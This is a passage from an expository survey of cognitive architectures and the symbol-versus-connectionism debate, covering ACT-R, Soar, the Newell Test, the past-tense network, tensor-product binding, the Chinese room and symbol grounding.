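Here tₖ is the time since the kth use, and d, usually 0.5, is the rate of decay. Suppose someone used a fact 4, 25 and 100 seconds ago. The sum is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8, and its logarithm is about −0.2. For a fact used only once, 100 seconds ago, the sum is 0.1 and the logarithm about −2.3. Retrieval time is proportional to e^(−A), so if the context contributes nothing, the second fact takes eight times as long to retrieve as the first.

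ACT-R also adds random noise to activation, so it sometimes retrieves the wrong fact, just as a person adding 3 and 4 might recall the sum of 3 and 5. When several productions match, ACT-R usually picks the one with the highest utility, a number it estimates from how often the production has led to success and how long that took. These numbers influence which fact or production ACT-R uses and when, and the chosen fact or production then determines what happens next.

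Niels Taatgen's ACT-R model of how children learn the English past tense uses both declarative memory and production rules. Children often say "gave" correctly, then go through a period of saying "gived", and later return to "gave". The model begins by either recalling a past tense it has heard or copying the pattern of another verb. Eventually it turns the copying into a general production that adds "-ed", which it starts to use even for irregular verbs. Meanwhile, each use of "gave" raises the activation of that form until the model goes back to recalling it. Rare verbs never gain enough activation, which explains why irregular verbs tend to be common ones. The model learns without having its mistakes corrected, but it assumes that irregular forms are easier to say, and ACT-R has no account of speech production to support that assumption.

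Anderson and Christian Lebiere, who developed ACT-R with him, also built much of the architecture out of neural networks. In this version, called ACT-RN, a fact is a pattern of connections between groups of units, and a production opens pathways between the current goal and a memory. They saw symbols and networks as compatible, since symbols describe an organisation that a suitably structured network can have.

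### The Newell Test

In 2003 Anderson and Lebiere turned Newell's constraints on a mind into a test for theories. They reduced his list to twelve criteria and proposed a way to judge each one, though they could not think of a satisfactory measure for evolution. For language, they suggested a reading comprehension test.

They applied the test to ACT-R and to classical connectionism, by which they meant networks of simple units that learn by adjusting their connections. They thought it unfair to grade their own theory against a rival, so they graded each result only relative to the same theory's other results. Each theory received one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst". Readers can therefore compare grades within a theory, but comparing the two theories' grades on the same criterion does not show which did better.

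| Criterion | Classical connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | mixed | better |
| Real-time performance | worse | best |
| Adaptive behaviour | better | better |
| Vast knowledge | worse | mixed |
| Coping with a changing world | mixed | better |
| Integrating knowledge | worse | mixed |
| Natural language | better | worse |
| Consciousness | worse | worse |
| Learning | better | better |
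| Development | better | worse |
| Evolution | worst | worst |
| Realisation in the brain | best | worse |

Anderson and Lebiere read Newell's first criterion as universal computation. His 1990 wording, "behave flexibly", seemed almost empty to them, but in 1980 he had clearly meant universality and had spent most of his paper proving that his model machine was universal. They called universality a fact of human cognition, which no record of human behaviour could establish.

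Anderson and Lebiere wanted a theory that could compute anything in principle but would also make mistakes and find some tasks harder than others. ACT-R could in principle imitate any Turing machine if its memory never failed. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves discs between pegs, it fails at the same points as people do, where it has to recall several goals. Anderson and Lebiere knew of the proofs that networks can be universal, but objected that these rely on constructions foreign to classical connectionism. They also complained that most connectionist models did only one task, whereas universality essentially means that a single system can do many.

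Anderson and Lebiere changed Newell's criterion about symbols more drastically. Newell had required a mind to use symbols and abstractions, which they thought confused a mechanism with what it achieves. They asked instead whether a theory could bring different pieces of knowledge together, as people do in drawing an analogy. This was fairer to connectionist theories, which would have failed the original criterion by definition. The change also hurt ACT-R, which received only a "mixed" grade despite having symbols of roughly Newell's kind, because its demonstrations were small and covered narrow domains.

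Some of the grades are now out of date. Anderson and Lebiere wrote that connectionist models were hardly ready to take the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Language models have since done well on that exam and on much harder ones, and a single model can do many tasks. This has weakened the complaints about limited knowledge and single-task models, although language models are transformers, which go beyond the simple networks that Anderson and Lebiere graded. The real-time criterion has held up better as a test of a theory of *people*. ACT-R predicts how long a person will take to answer, which a language model doesn't do even when it answers correctly.

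### From a common model to a hybrid hypothesis

Newell had hoped that several unified theories would compete. By 2015 there were many architectures. *Newell's Vision after 25 Years* (Gunzelmann, 2015) describes a conference symposium at which Marieke van Vugt reported that few psychologists used them and that there were complaints that the theories were unfalsifiable. Glenn Gunzelmann, the organiser, said that researchers increasingly used architectures to explain isolated phenomena, and that most of the simulated people never became hungry, tired or angry. Dario Salvucci noted that the field had largely neglected one of the remedies Newell had proposed in the 1970s, a single program that does many tasks.

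Two years later, Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom tried to set down what the builders of architectures agreed on. They called the result a standard model of the mind, later renamed the Common Model of Cognition. It keeps symbol structures but does not require every symbol to designate something. It also attaches numbers, called metadata, to symbols and structures, which influence how the architecture processes them. For example, the metadata attached to a fact can record how often a person has used it.

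In 1989 Soar, unlike Act*, attached no strengths to its memories. According to Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), Soar still represents most knowledge as symbol structures, but it now maintains numbers that affect which structures it retrieves and learns. Laird defends the use of symbols by arguing that there are enough regularities above the level of neurons to capture how the mind functions.

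Agreement among architectures is only modest evidence for a common model. Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, questioned whether the standards of evidence behind this convergence were high enough. Soar and ACT-R both grew out of production systems at Carnegie Mellon, and Rosenbloom helped develop Soar before starting his own architecture, Sigma, so the three may share mistakes. In 2021 Andrea Stocco and colleagues, including the model's three originators, reported support for the common model from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain-imaging data. Researchers can use such data to show which regions influence one another, but not whether those regions contain symbols.

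Rosenbloom later revised the symbol-system hypothesis itself. In 2023 he argued that neural networks had damaged both of its claims, that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence and that they are sufficient for it. Neural networks threaten the necessity claim because they may be a different route to intelligence. They weaken the sufficiency claim because Newell and Simon had supported it with the successes of symbolic programs, and numerical methods now do many of the same tasks better. A universal symbol system could still run those methods as software, so the sufficiency claim survives in principle, but without the practical evidence that once made it persuasive.

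He proposed replacing the old hypothesis with "Hybrid symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action." A hybrid symbol is a symbol with a number attached. A second hypothesis makes the same claim about cognitive architectures, where speed matters and software may be too slow.

Rosenbloom then argued that neural networks are themselves hybrid symbol systems, and that their successes therefore support the new hypothesis. His example is a small feedforward network that takes in one word as six numbers and produces another word. Each input unit is a symbol, and its activation is the number attached to it. Together, the six units form a structure that designates the input word. Each link designates the process of multiplying the activation passing through it by the link's weight. Later units designate the process of adding up their inputs and transforming the total.

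Newell's 1989 definition excludes this network and any other feedforward network with fixed weights. Rosenbloom can include it because his symbols only have to be indivisible and distinct from one another. Almost any device with distinguishable parts and adjustable quantities would then qualify, so it is hard to imagine an intelligent machine that would not. The main threat he considers is that intelligence might depend on quantum effects that no hybrid system can capture. An intelligent system that used symbols without attaching quantities to them would also be a counterexample.

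The sufficiency claim also becomes much weaker. Newell and Simon held that *any* symbol system of sufficient size could be organised to be intelligent, whereas Rosenbloom claims this of only some hybrid systems. If people are hybrid symbol systems, as the necessity claim implies, then at least one kind of hybrid system is intelligent, and sufficiency follows without further evidence. The hypothesis about architectures is more informative, because it implies that a mind cannot leave all its numerical processing to software. Someone could refute this implication by building a purely symbolic architecture that was fast enough.

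Rosenbloom is continuing to redefine symbols in a book, *On Minds*, which his 2025 memoir lists as in preparation. Others have tried to combine the two kinds of system directly. *Bridging Generative Networks with the Common Model of Cognition* (2024) proposes a way to connect generative neural networks, which produce text and images, to the Common Model. It describes this as one of the less explored ways of joining symbolic reasoning to statistical learning, and there is no consensus on which way is best.

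## The connectionist view that symbols only approximate the mind

In the 1980s, a group of psychologists and computer scientists proposed to model the mind with numerical networks of simple units, and to treat symbols and rules as a rough description of how the networks behave. This approach, which became known as connectionism or parallel distributed processing, differs from hybrid architectures, which start with symbols and attach numbers to them. *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, starts by observing that people were far better than machines at recognising objects in natural scenes, understanding language and recalling whatever suits the occasion, though they were neither quicker nor more precise. Connectionists thought the brain was a different kind of machine, better suited to these tasks, whereas the usual explanation in artificial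 intelligence was that machines lacked the right software.

### A network that learned the past tense

The English past tense seemed to show that people have rules in their heads. In the second of the three stages that Taatgen modelled, children say "gived" for "gave" and add "-ed" to invented verbs, turning "rick" into "ricked". They can't have memorised "ricked", so many linguists concluded that they had unconsciously learned a rule.

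In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland described a network that goes through stages similar to children's without containing a rule. They compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern forms as balls of wax press on one another, with no plan of the pattern in the wax.

The network has 460 input units for the sound of a verb and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense. Each unit represents a combination of features of three neighbouring sounds. For example, one unit is active for any word with a vowel between two consonants that interrupt the airflow, such as the k and m in "came". A weighted link runs from every input unit to every output unit, which makes 211,600 weights. An output unit adds up the weights from the active input units and switches on with probability

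p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net − θ)/T))

where net is the total, θ is the unit's threshold and T sets the amount of randomness. During training, the program compares each output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit is off when it should be on, the program adds 1 to the weight from every active input unit and lowers the threshold by 1. If the unit is on when it should be off, the program does the opposite.

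Rumelhart and McClelland explained the effect of this with a toy network of eight input and eight output units. Each input switches on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular output keeps the first two and swaps 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. Of the 18 possible inputs, only 1-4-7 is irregular and stays as it is. The following weights, which are illustrative, let output unit 7 respond correctly to all 18 if its threshold is zero:

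| Input unit | 1 | 2 or 3 | 4 | 5 or 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight to output unit 7 | +40 | −20 | +40 | −20 | −60 | +60 |

The total for 2-5-8 is +20, so output unit 7 tends to switch on, as the rule requires. The total for 2-5-7 is −100, so the unit stays off. The exception, 1-4-7, has a total of 40 + 40 − 60 = +20, which keeps unit 7 on. Its regular neighbours, 1-5-7 and 2-4-7, both have totals of −40.

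The network has no address for the exception and no instruction to swap 7 with 8. The weight from input unit 7 affects nine of the 18 patterns, and the weight from unit 1 affects six. The same few weights therefore serve as both memory and program. Newell's definition requires a memory whose structures can change independently, but changing any weight in this network affects several patterns.

This is why learning new verbs can disturb old ones. When Rumelhart and McClelland trained the toy network on the exception and one regular pattern, it soon got each unit right about 90% of the time. They then added the other 16 patterns, and within ten rounds it was treating the exception as regular. It needed about 500 rounds to get nearly everything right.

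Rumelhart and McClelland trained the full network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and after ten rounds added 410 more, most of them regular. For about the next 20 rounds, forms such as "gived" were stronger than the correct forms of the common irregular verbs. The correct forms then recovered. They also tested the network on 86 verbs that were not in its training set. Of the 72 regular ones, it gave only the correct form for 48, the correct form alongside another for 12, only wrong forms for six, and no clear answer for the remaining six. For "cling", it gave both "clinged" and "clung", which suggests that it had learned some of the patterns among irregular verbs.

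In a long 1988 critique, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that the network's stages came largely from its training schedule. Regular verbs made up 20% of its vocabulary for the first ten rounds and then suddenly 80%, whereas the proportion in children's vocabularies stays much steadier. Rumelhart and McClelland had admitted that they exaggerated the change, though they pointed out that children's vocabularies do grow explosively at some point. Pinker and Prince also noted that the network receives only the sound of a verb, so it must give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense, although the correct forms are "rang" and "wrung". They added that it could easily learn to form the past tense by reversing the sounds of every word, which no human language does.

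Some of these faults are specific to this network. A network with extra units for meaning could distinguish "ring" from "wring", and later connectionists got similar stages from vocabularies that grew more smoothly. Twenty-five years later, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it was unclear who had won the debate, although the model's main ideas had spread through research on language.

McClelland and Patterson argue that the evidence favours networks, because children learn the regular past tense gradually and their use of it depends on a verb's sound and meaning. They would expect a symbolic rule to appear suddenly and apply to every verb in the same way. This evidence counts against all-or-nothing rules, but not against every theory with symbols. In Taatgen's ACT-R model of the stages of past-tense learning, for example, rules compete with memories whose strength changes gradually.

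### Rules as an approximation

The past-tense network models one skill, but Paul Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) developed the idea into a claim about the whole mind. Smolensky distinguished the conscious following of rules, as when a beginner works through a physics problem step by step, from intuition, which includes perception, fluent speech and most expert skill. He accepted that a program of Newell's kind describes conscious rule-following well, and even that this part of the mind can be idealised as a universal computer. But he denied that intuition consists of similar rules that run unconsciously.

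In Smolensky's theory, a concept such as coffee corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. He called the activities of single units subsymbols. Precise laws govern how units affect one another, but the laws that relate whole concepts are only approximate.

He compared this to physics, where Newton's laws predict the path of a thrown ball extremely well but fail for an electron in an atom. Quantum mechanics covers both and explains why Newton's laws work for the ball. Similarly, the rule "add -ed" gives the past tense of most English verbs, but the theory of the network is supposed to explain why the rule usually works and which errors people make when it does not.

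Pylyshyn suggested in a debate that a network's representation of coffee should be its pattern for a cup with coffee minus its pattern for an empty cup. Smolensky pointed out that the result still includes features such as "brown liquid touching porcelain", and that starting from a can of coffee would give a different pattern. The two patterns are similar enough to have many of the same effects but are not identical, whereas every token of the symbol "coffee" in a Lisp program is the same.

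John McCarthy, the inventor of Lisp, wrote in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987) that a level between symbols and neurons was plausible enough to be worth exploring. He was even more interested in the conjecture that the symbolic level is not self-sufficient, particularly where intuition matters.

If Smolensky is right, the brain has no symbol level in Newell's full sense. A psychologist who knew every symbol in a person's mind would still make wrong predictions about intuition, and could correct them only by looking at the units.

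In 1988, connectionists could not support everything the physics analogy implied. Smolensky acknowledged that it was far from clear whether networks had enough computational power for high-level thought. He also did not regard their units as neurons, because neurons have positions in space and many types of signal, while the units in most models have neither. He said a network's equations describe the network exactly but the brain only approximately, and possibly quite roughly. He therefore could not claim to have found the exact laws of the mind, only a level of description at which he expected the approximation to be better.

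Smolensky also sketched how a network could follow explicit rules. Once it had learned a language, it could store a sentence such as "if the light is red, stop" as a pattern of activity. A red light would recreate part of the pattern, the network's memory would fill in the rest, and its skill with language would let it carry out the instruction. With practice, other weights would produce the action directly. Following rules this way would give the network interpretation, one of Newell's four functions, as a skill. Smolensky admitted that most existing networks did not do this.

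### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn thought the argument about rules missed the point. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they observed that a computer's rules can be built into its circuits and need not be written down anywhere, but the data it works on must be explicit. So children could still be symbol-manipulating machines even if they never represent a rule for the past tense.

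Fodor and Pylyshyn called a theory of mind Classical if it holds that the mind has complex representations, whose meaning depends on the meanings of their parts and how the parts fit together, and that mental processes respond to this structure. For example, a machine might write P on its tape whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears. It will do this for any P and Q, including ones it has never met. A simple network might instead have one node labelled "A and B" linked to another labelled "A". Only the label "A and B" has parts, not the node itself, so the link doesn't help the network infer "C" from "C and D".

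They then argued that human thought needs this kind of structure because it is systematic. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who learned a language from a phrase book might know one sentence without the other, but no native speaker does. A theory in which the two sentences have the same parts can explain why people who understand one also understand the other, but a theory that treats them as unrelated nodes does not.

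McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, describes the resulting dilemma. If connectionists cannot explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate, but if they explain it by building a Classical system out of units, they have not offered an alternative. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to networks as a theory of how the brain implements symbols.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because Classical structure allows systematicity but does not guarantee it. One could give Soar productions for understanding "John loves the girl" and no other sentence. To explain why people's understanding is never this limited, a Classical theorist has to add that the mind's processes apply to every expression of the same form. Connectionists may make a similar assumption about how networks develop, if they can build a network that satisfies it. Few networks in 1988 could satisfy this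 assumption, although present language models recombine familiar words far more reliably.

### A sentence as a sum of products

Smolensky's way of building one was tensor-product binding. Each word is a list of numbers, called a vector, and so is each role in the sentence, such as subject or object. To bind a word to a role, the network multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. It then adds up the results for all the words. Take "John loves Mary", with small made-up vectors:

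```
Words:   John = (1, 2)          loves = (2, 5)        Mary = (3, 1)
Roles:   subject = (1, 1, 0)    verb = (0, 0, 1)      object = (1, -1, 0)

John as subject      1   1   0
                     2   2   0

loves as verb        0   0   2
                     0   0   5

Mary as object       3  -3   0
                     1  -1   0

"John loves Mary"    4  -2   2
                     3   1   5
```

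The six numbers at the bottom are the activities of six units. To find the subject, the network multiplies each row by the subject vector entry by entry and adds the products, which gives 4 − 2 = 2 for the top row and 3 + 1 = 4 for the bottom one. Dividing both by 2, the sum of the subject vector's squared entries, gives (1, 2), the vector for John. The same method with the object vector gives (3, 1), the vector for Mary.

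Reversing the signs of the two units in the middle column produces

```
"Mary loves John"    4   2   2
                     3  -1   5
```

Binding Mary to the subject and John to the object would give this same pattern. Two fixed weights of −1 can therefore exchange the subject and object of any such sentence, whatever the names, without first taking the sentence apart. The network treats the two sentences systematically. *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (Chater and Oaksford, 1990) cited earlier attempts to give networks structured representations and concluded that structure could not be the main disagreement between the two sides.

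It is harder to say whether the six units implement a Classical system. Fodor and Pylyshyn required a complex expression to contain its parts literally, but no unit or group of units here holds John alone. The 4 in the top row, for example, is 1 from John plus 3 from Mary. Fodor and McLaughlin objected in 1990 that parts which are not actually present cannot cause anything. But Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed a Classical machine to spread each symbol over its whole memory, as some optical storage does. By that standard, a pattern from which every word can be recovered exactly seems to contain the words, so tensor-product binding in this exact form looks like an implementation of symbol structures.

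That changes if the role vectors overlap. Let the object vector be (1, −0.8, 0). Asking for the subject of "John loves Mary" in the same way now gives (1.3, 2.1), which is John with a trace of Mary. This is usually close enough to identify John. But if another name has a similar vector, the network may confuse the two, and the likely confusions can be predicted only from the numbers. Smolensky needs cases like this, where the symbolic description is approximately true and its errors can be explained at the lower level.

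Neither version is yet a symbol system by Newell's definition. The six units can represent and transform a sentence, but they cannot treat it as an instruction and carry it out. A network can therefore be systematic without being universal, so Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument would not establish Newell's hypothesis even if it succeeded. The hypothesis also requires the mind to interpret symbols as instructions, and people's ability to follow new instructions is better evidence for that.

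Tensor products also grow quickly. If a word takes 100 units and a role takes ten, a simple sentence needs 1,000 units. A sentence inside another, as in "Fred thinks that John loves Mary", needs 10,000, and each further level multiplies the number by ten. This limits how deeply a brain using tensor products could nest sentences. People also struggle with some nested sentences, but Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that others are easy, such as "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat".

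### Newell's comparison of Soar with networks

Newell took connectionism seriously but gave it little space. As Suppes mentions, he acknowledged in the introduction to his 1990 book that its rising tide might sweep over all of cognitive science, and compared it with Soar in about five pages near the end. Soar and the networks of that time do have features in common:

| | Soar | Networks of the 1980s |
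|---|---|---|
| Long-term knowledge | separate productions | weights that many memories use |
| Retrieval | by content, in parallel | by content, in parallel |
| Learning | continual, with a new chunk after one experience | usually many small changes over many examples |
| Choosing the next step | one decision at a time | no separate decision procedure in most models |
| Following new instructions | possible with suitable productions | not possible across a wide range of tasks |

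Newell's account of levels leaves room for both symbols and neural networks. Soar needs something that can match a production in about 10 milliseconds, and a neural network could do this. Networks would then explain how the brain retrieves a structure, and Soar would explain what the person does with it. Anderson and Lebiere later took a similar approach, building much of ACT-R out of networks. This division works only if the network's details affect only the speed and reliability of the symbolic processing above it, which Smolensky denied.

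Suppes wanted a much fuller comparison and thought Newell was better prepared than most to write it. He doubted that either existing networks or purely symbolic theories could explain cognition. He traced networks back to the behaviourists' stimulus–response theories. Newell rejected those theories as too simple, and Suppes replied that purely symbolic theories were too simple as well. In particular, people face uncertainty whenever they perceive, plan, act or learn. Probability is central to connectionism, but Suppes found no central place for it in Soar. The criticism was fair, and Soar's developers have since added numbers that affect what it retrieves and learns.

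Suppes was also disappointed that Newell, the leading advocate of symbols, had so little to say about language, the most obvious case of people using them. He observed that animals without language also have most of the features that were supposed to make Soar resemble human thought, such as pursuing goals and being open to interruption.

Jordan Pollack, who reviewed the book in *On wings of knowledge* (1993), had built a rival kind of memory. The review's references include his 1990 paper on recursive distributed representations and work on computation at the edge of chaos and on intelligence without representation. Pollack's network avoids the growth of tensor products by learning to compress two patterns into one that is the same size as either. To store "John (loves Mary)", it compresses "loves" and "Mary" into one pattern, then compresses that pattern with "John". A second set of weights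 reverses the steps. Every structure uses the same number of units, but small errors build up as the structures get deeper. Such a network suggests that structures like those in a Lisp program could arise through learning, without an architecture like Soar's.

### What counts as mere implementation

Both sides agree that networks can implement symbol systems. Siegelmann and Sontag's networks, which simulate a Turing machine exactly, are clear examples. But the two sides mean different things by "implementation."

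For Smolensky, a network merely implements a symbolic program if the program gives a complete and exact account of what the system thinks and does. Describing the network then adds no more to that account than describing a computer's circuits adds to an account of its software. He wrote that this would be a defeat for connectionism. If only the units can explain a network's errors, the network is more than an implementation, even if symbols describe it well most of the time.

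Fodor and Pylyshyn count a network as an implementation if its representations have Classical structure and its processes respond to that structure. They hold that behaviour comes from symbols interacting with the medium that holds them, so they do not expect symbols alone to predict behaviour exactly, and the medium can be what makes behaviour variable or unreliable. They could therefore count the network with overlapping roles as an implementation, but Smolensky could not, although both sides agree about what each unit does.

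The word "implement" is also ambiguous in another way. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* distinguishes implementing some language of thought from implementing a particular system that someone has already designed, such as a production system. It argues that some of the most interesting networks implement a language of thought in a new way. If so, connectionists could discover how the mind works, and Fodor could still be right that it uses structured symbols. This divides the credit sensibly, but it leaves open how much of psychology the structured symbols explain.

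Whether a theory of the mind needs to describe a network's units depends on which facts it has to explain. If it only has to explain why people can understand both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", symbolic structure is enough. If it must also explain why someone confuses two particular names, or takes longer over one verb than another, the units may be necessary. Newell could not dismiss such facts as details of implementation, because he treated errors and response times as some of the best evidence about the architecture. If only a network can predict them, Soar is incomplete as a theory of human cognition, even if every person is a symbol system.

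## The objection that manipulated symbols have no meaning

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that even a program that behaved exactly like a person would manipulate symbols without understanding any of them. He was arguing against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them. He counted Newell among the supporters of this view and cited the 1979 talk that became *Physical Symbol Systems*.

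His main example was a set of programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but a program of this kind can answer "no" when asked, because it has a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants.

### The Chinese room

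Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. English rules tell him how to match the characters by their shapes and which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call what he hands back the answers. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories equally well, but those he understands. In outline, the argument is:

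1. A person can carry out any program by hand, going only by the shapes of the symbols.
2. Someone who carried out a program for answering questions in Chinese would not understand Chinese as a result.
3. If running the right program were enough for understanding, anyone who ran it would understand.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the program is.

Searle's objection is to the hypothesis's claim of sufficiency. On necessity, he wrote only that nobody had given any reason to think such programs necessary, so people might still need symbols and something else as well.

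The argument also grants that the room produces the right effects, at least in written Chinese. Newell and Simon claimed that symbol systems are sufficient for general intelligent *action*, which they described as behaviour "we can recognize by its effects", so the room is no counterexample to their 1975 hypothesis. The argument does threaten Newell's broader claim, made a few years later, that the symbols in such machines are the same ones people use every day. Commenting on that passage, Port wrote that Newell came close to defining strong AI as Searle described it.

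Many people reply that the person in the room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and carry them out in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, compared the person and the process to Mr Hyde and Dr Jekyll, who share a body. Everyone agrees that Hyde, who carries out the process, knows no Chinese, but McCarthy argued that Jekyll, who is the process, might know it if he meets the other conditions for understanding.

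McCarthy's reply exposes a weakness in the third premise. Suppose that someone who has never heard of chess memorises a chess program as rules for changing strings of digits. By following the rules, this person could beat a grandmaster without knowing that there was a game. A process in someone's head can therefore have abilities that the person lacks. Understanding may or may not be like skill at chess in this respect, but the third premise assumes that it is not.

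Searle's better answer to the systems reply is that it gives no independent reason to believe that the system understands. Its only evidence is the system's behaviour, and the dispute is about whether behaviour is enough. He added that if having an input, an output and a program in between were enough, stomachs would understand too. This is less of a problem for Newell, whose definition of a symbol system excludes stomachs because they contain no structures that give access to other structures or specify operations. Searle later argued that such facts about computation depend on an observer.

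The objection also applies to neural networks. Searle imagined a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The right answers come out, but Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese.

Searle accepted that machines can think, since he considered brains to be machines. He thought that understanding depends on the brain's causal powers, much as photosynthesis depends on a particular chemistry, and he pointed out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. But some simulations do reproduce what they simulate, as when a simulated adding machine adds. The comparison with rain therefore supports his argument only if understanding is more like rain than like addition, and Searle never identified the causal powers that would make it more like rain.

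### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), agreed that manipulating symbols isn't enough for meaning, but thought one could add what was missing. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that his objection is also narrower than Searle's, because it applies to symbolic programs but not to connectionist networks.

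Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a second language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains one unfamiliar string of characters with others, and looking those up leads to still more. This would be extremely difficult but perhaps not impossible, since people have deciphered ancient languages. They could do so because they already knew a language and a good deal about the world. In Harnad's second version, the learner lacks this advantage and must learn Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary. He thought this was impossible, and that a purely symbolic program was in the same position.

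Harnad's solution begins with two kinds of representation that are not symbols. The first is a copy of what reaches the senses, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. An animal can compare these copies to tell how alike two horses look. But the copies vary endlessly and blend into those of donkeys and mules, so to recognise a horse as a horse, the animal also needs a second representation, which keeps only the features that distinguish horses from everything it might confuse with them. Harnad suggested that a connectionist network could learn these features from examples, with feedback about the correct names.

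The name "horse" then becomes an elementary symbol, tied to horses by the network. If the system has learned "stripes" in the same way, it can combine the two:

zebra = horse + stripes

Someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from its description, so "zebra" is connected to the world through the words that define it. Harnad thought the rest of a language could be built up this way. The method works well for things with a characteristic look, but it is much harder to see how to define "debt" or "unless" using the names of visible things.

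The two kinds of representation also make this proposal different from simply adding a camera to a computer. Harnad thought it a mistake to treat the mind as a self-contained symbol system that only needs sensors, because finding the things that symbols refer to is most of the task. In his scheme, symbols always depend on perception, so there is no separate symbol level of the kind Newell described. His zebra example does not quite establish this. The two elementary words depend on perception, but once they are in place, a Lisp program could join them without information about how horses look. Newell could therefore accept that networks connect symbols to the world and still maintain that thinking operates on the symbols.

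### A robot and a cup

Harnad defined a symbol system as one that manipulates tokens by explicit rules, based only on their shapes, so that an observer can consistently interpret them. Newell and Simon had described the formal logic of the early twentieth century in almost the same way, calling it a game with meaningless tokens. They thought computing had since added designation, which ties an expression to something the system can affect or respond to through that expression.

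In the later account of Newell and colleagues, a symbol only gives access to a structure in memory, and it takes the whole system to represent anything outside. A simple robot shows the difference. Its camera finds a cup of tea on a table, and the robot stores a record that its arm can use to fetch the cup:

```
CUP7:   (kind: cup   position: table   contents: tea)
```

In the earlier account, the symbol CUP7 designates both the record and the cup, because a program that receives the symbol can find the record and move the cup. In the later account, CUP7 is a symbol only because it leads to the record, and the robot represents the cup through its camera, arm, programs and memory together.

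Now suppose an engineer runs the same programs on a computer without a camera or an arm, and types in a made-up record of a cup. In a third case, the engineer connects the programs to a warehouse camera and a crane, so they handle shipping containers, but the record still contains the token "cup".

| Set-up | What CUP7 designates (earlier account) | What CUP7 gives access to (later account) | What the whole system represents (later account) |
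|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in the kitchen | the record and the cup | the record | the cup |
| Computer with a made-up record | the record only | the record | nothing outside it |
| Crane in the warehouse | the record and a container | the record | a container |

The two accounts agree about which outside thing is involved in each case, but disagree about whether the connection to it is part of what a symbol does. In the later account, the symbol does the same thing in all three cases.

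The earlier account's formal requirements concern symbols for expressions and for the machine's own processes, which are all inside the machine. The disconnected computer in the second row can meet them all. So on either definition, a machine can be a symbol system without referring to anything outside itself.

The representation law in Newell's 1990 book partly explains how a whole system can represent the world. In a robot that handles a cup, the camera encodes and the arm decodes, and the law holds if the result matches what happens to the cup. The same internal operations can satisfy the law for cups in a kitchen and for containers in a warehouse, so what they represent depends on the equipment that encodes and decodes.

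Mistakes are a problem for any account based on dependence. Suppose that in poor light the camera also reports bowls as cups. The robot's behaviour now depends on a bowl, so by the earlier definition the record designates the bowl. But nothing in the definition makes "cup" the wrong label for it. For this robot, the token could equally mean "cup or badly lit bowl", in which case the robot has made no mistake. The representation law helps here, because a program that lifts cups by the handle will fail on a bowl, and the predicted result will not match the real one. But the mismatch doesn't show whether the fault is in the record or in the program for lifting.

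### Nilsson's reply and Searle's answer to it

In a 2007 defence of the hypothesis, Nilsson argued that critics who complain about grounding have overlooked designation. *Lecture 2 Quotes* reproduces his statement that the hypothesis "explicitly assumes that, whenever necessary, symbols will be grounded" through the system's senses and limbs. The lecturer who compiled the notes thinks Newell and Simon were partly responsible, because their misleading account of list processing, in which symbols led only to other symbol structures, caused many of the later misunderstandings.

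Nilsson's reply represents the hypothesis fairly, because general intelligent action has to suit real situations, and a disconnected computer would not show it until someone gave it a way to sense and act. But the reply does not solve Harnad's problem. Nilsson assumes that a system will have grounded symbols whenever it needs them, without explaining how it gets them. Harnad thought that explaining this was nearly the same task as explaining cognition.

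Searle had already answered a similar reply in 1980. He imagined the room inside a robot, with some of the Chinese characters coming from its camera and others controlling its motors. The man inside doesn't know this and only follows the rules. By Newell and Simon's definition, a character could designate a cup for this robot, because the arm reaches for the cup when the character comes out. The man still doesn't understand the character, so Searle could say that causal dependence is not understanding.

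Designation may be necessary for understanding, but it is too easy to achieve to be sufficient. A parcel-sorting machine reads a code on each parcel and sends it down the right chute. Its behaviour depends on the parcel, so by the 1975 definition its record of the code designates the parcel, yet hardly anyone would conclude that the machine understands what a parcel is. A defender can reply that the man in the Chinese room is the wrong place to look for understanding, but that doesn't answer this example, which involves no man.

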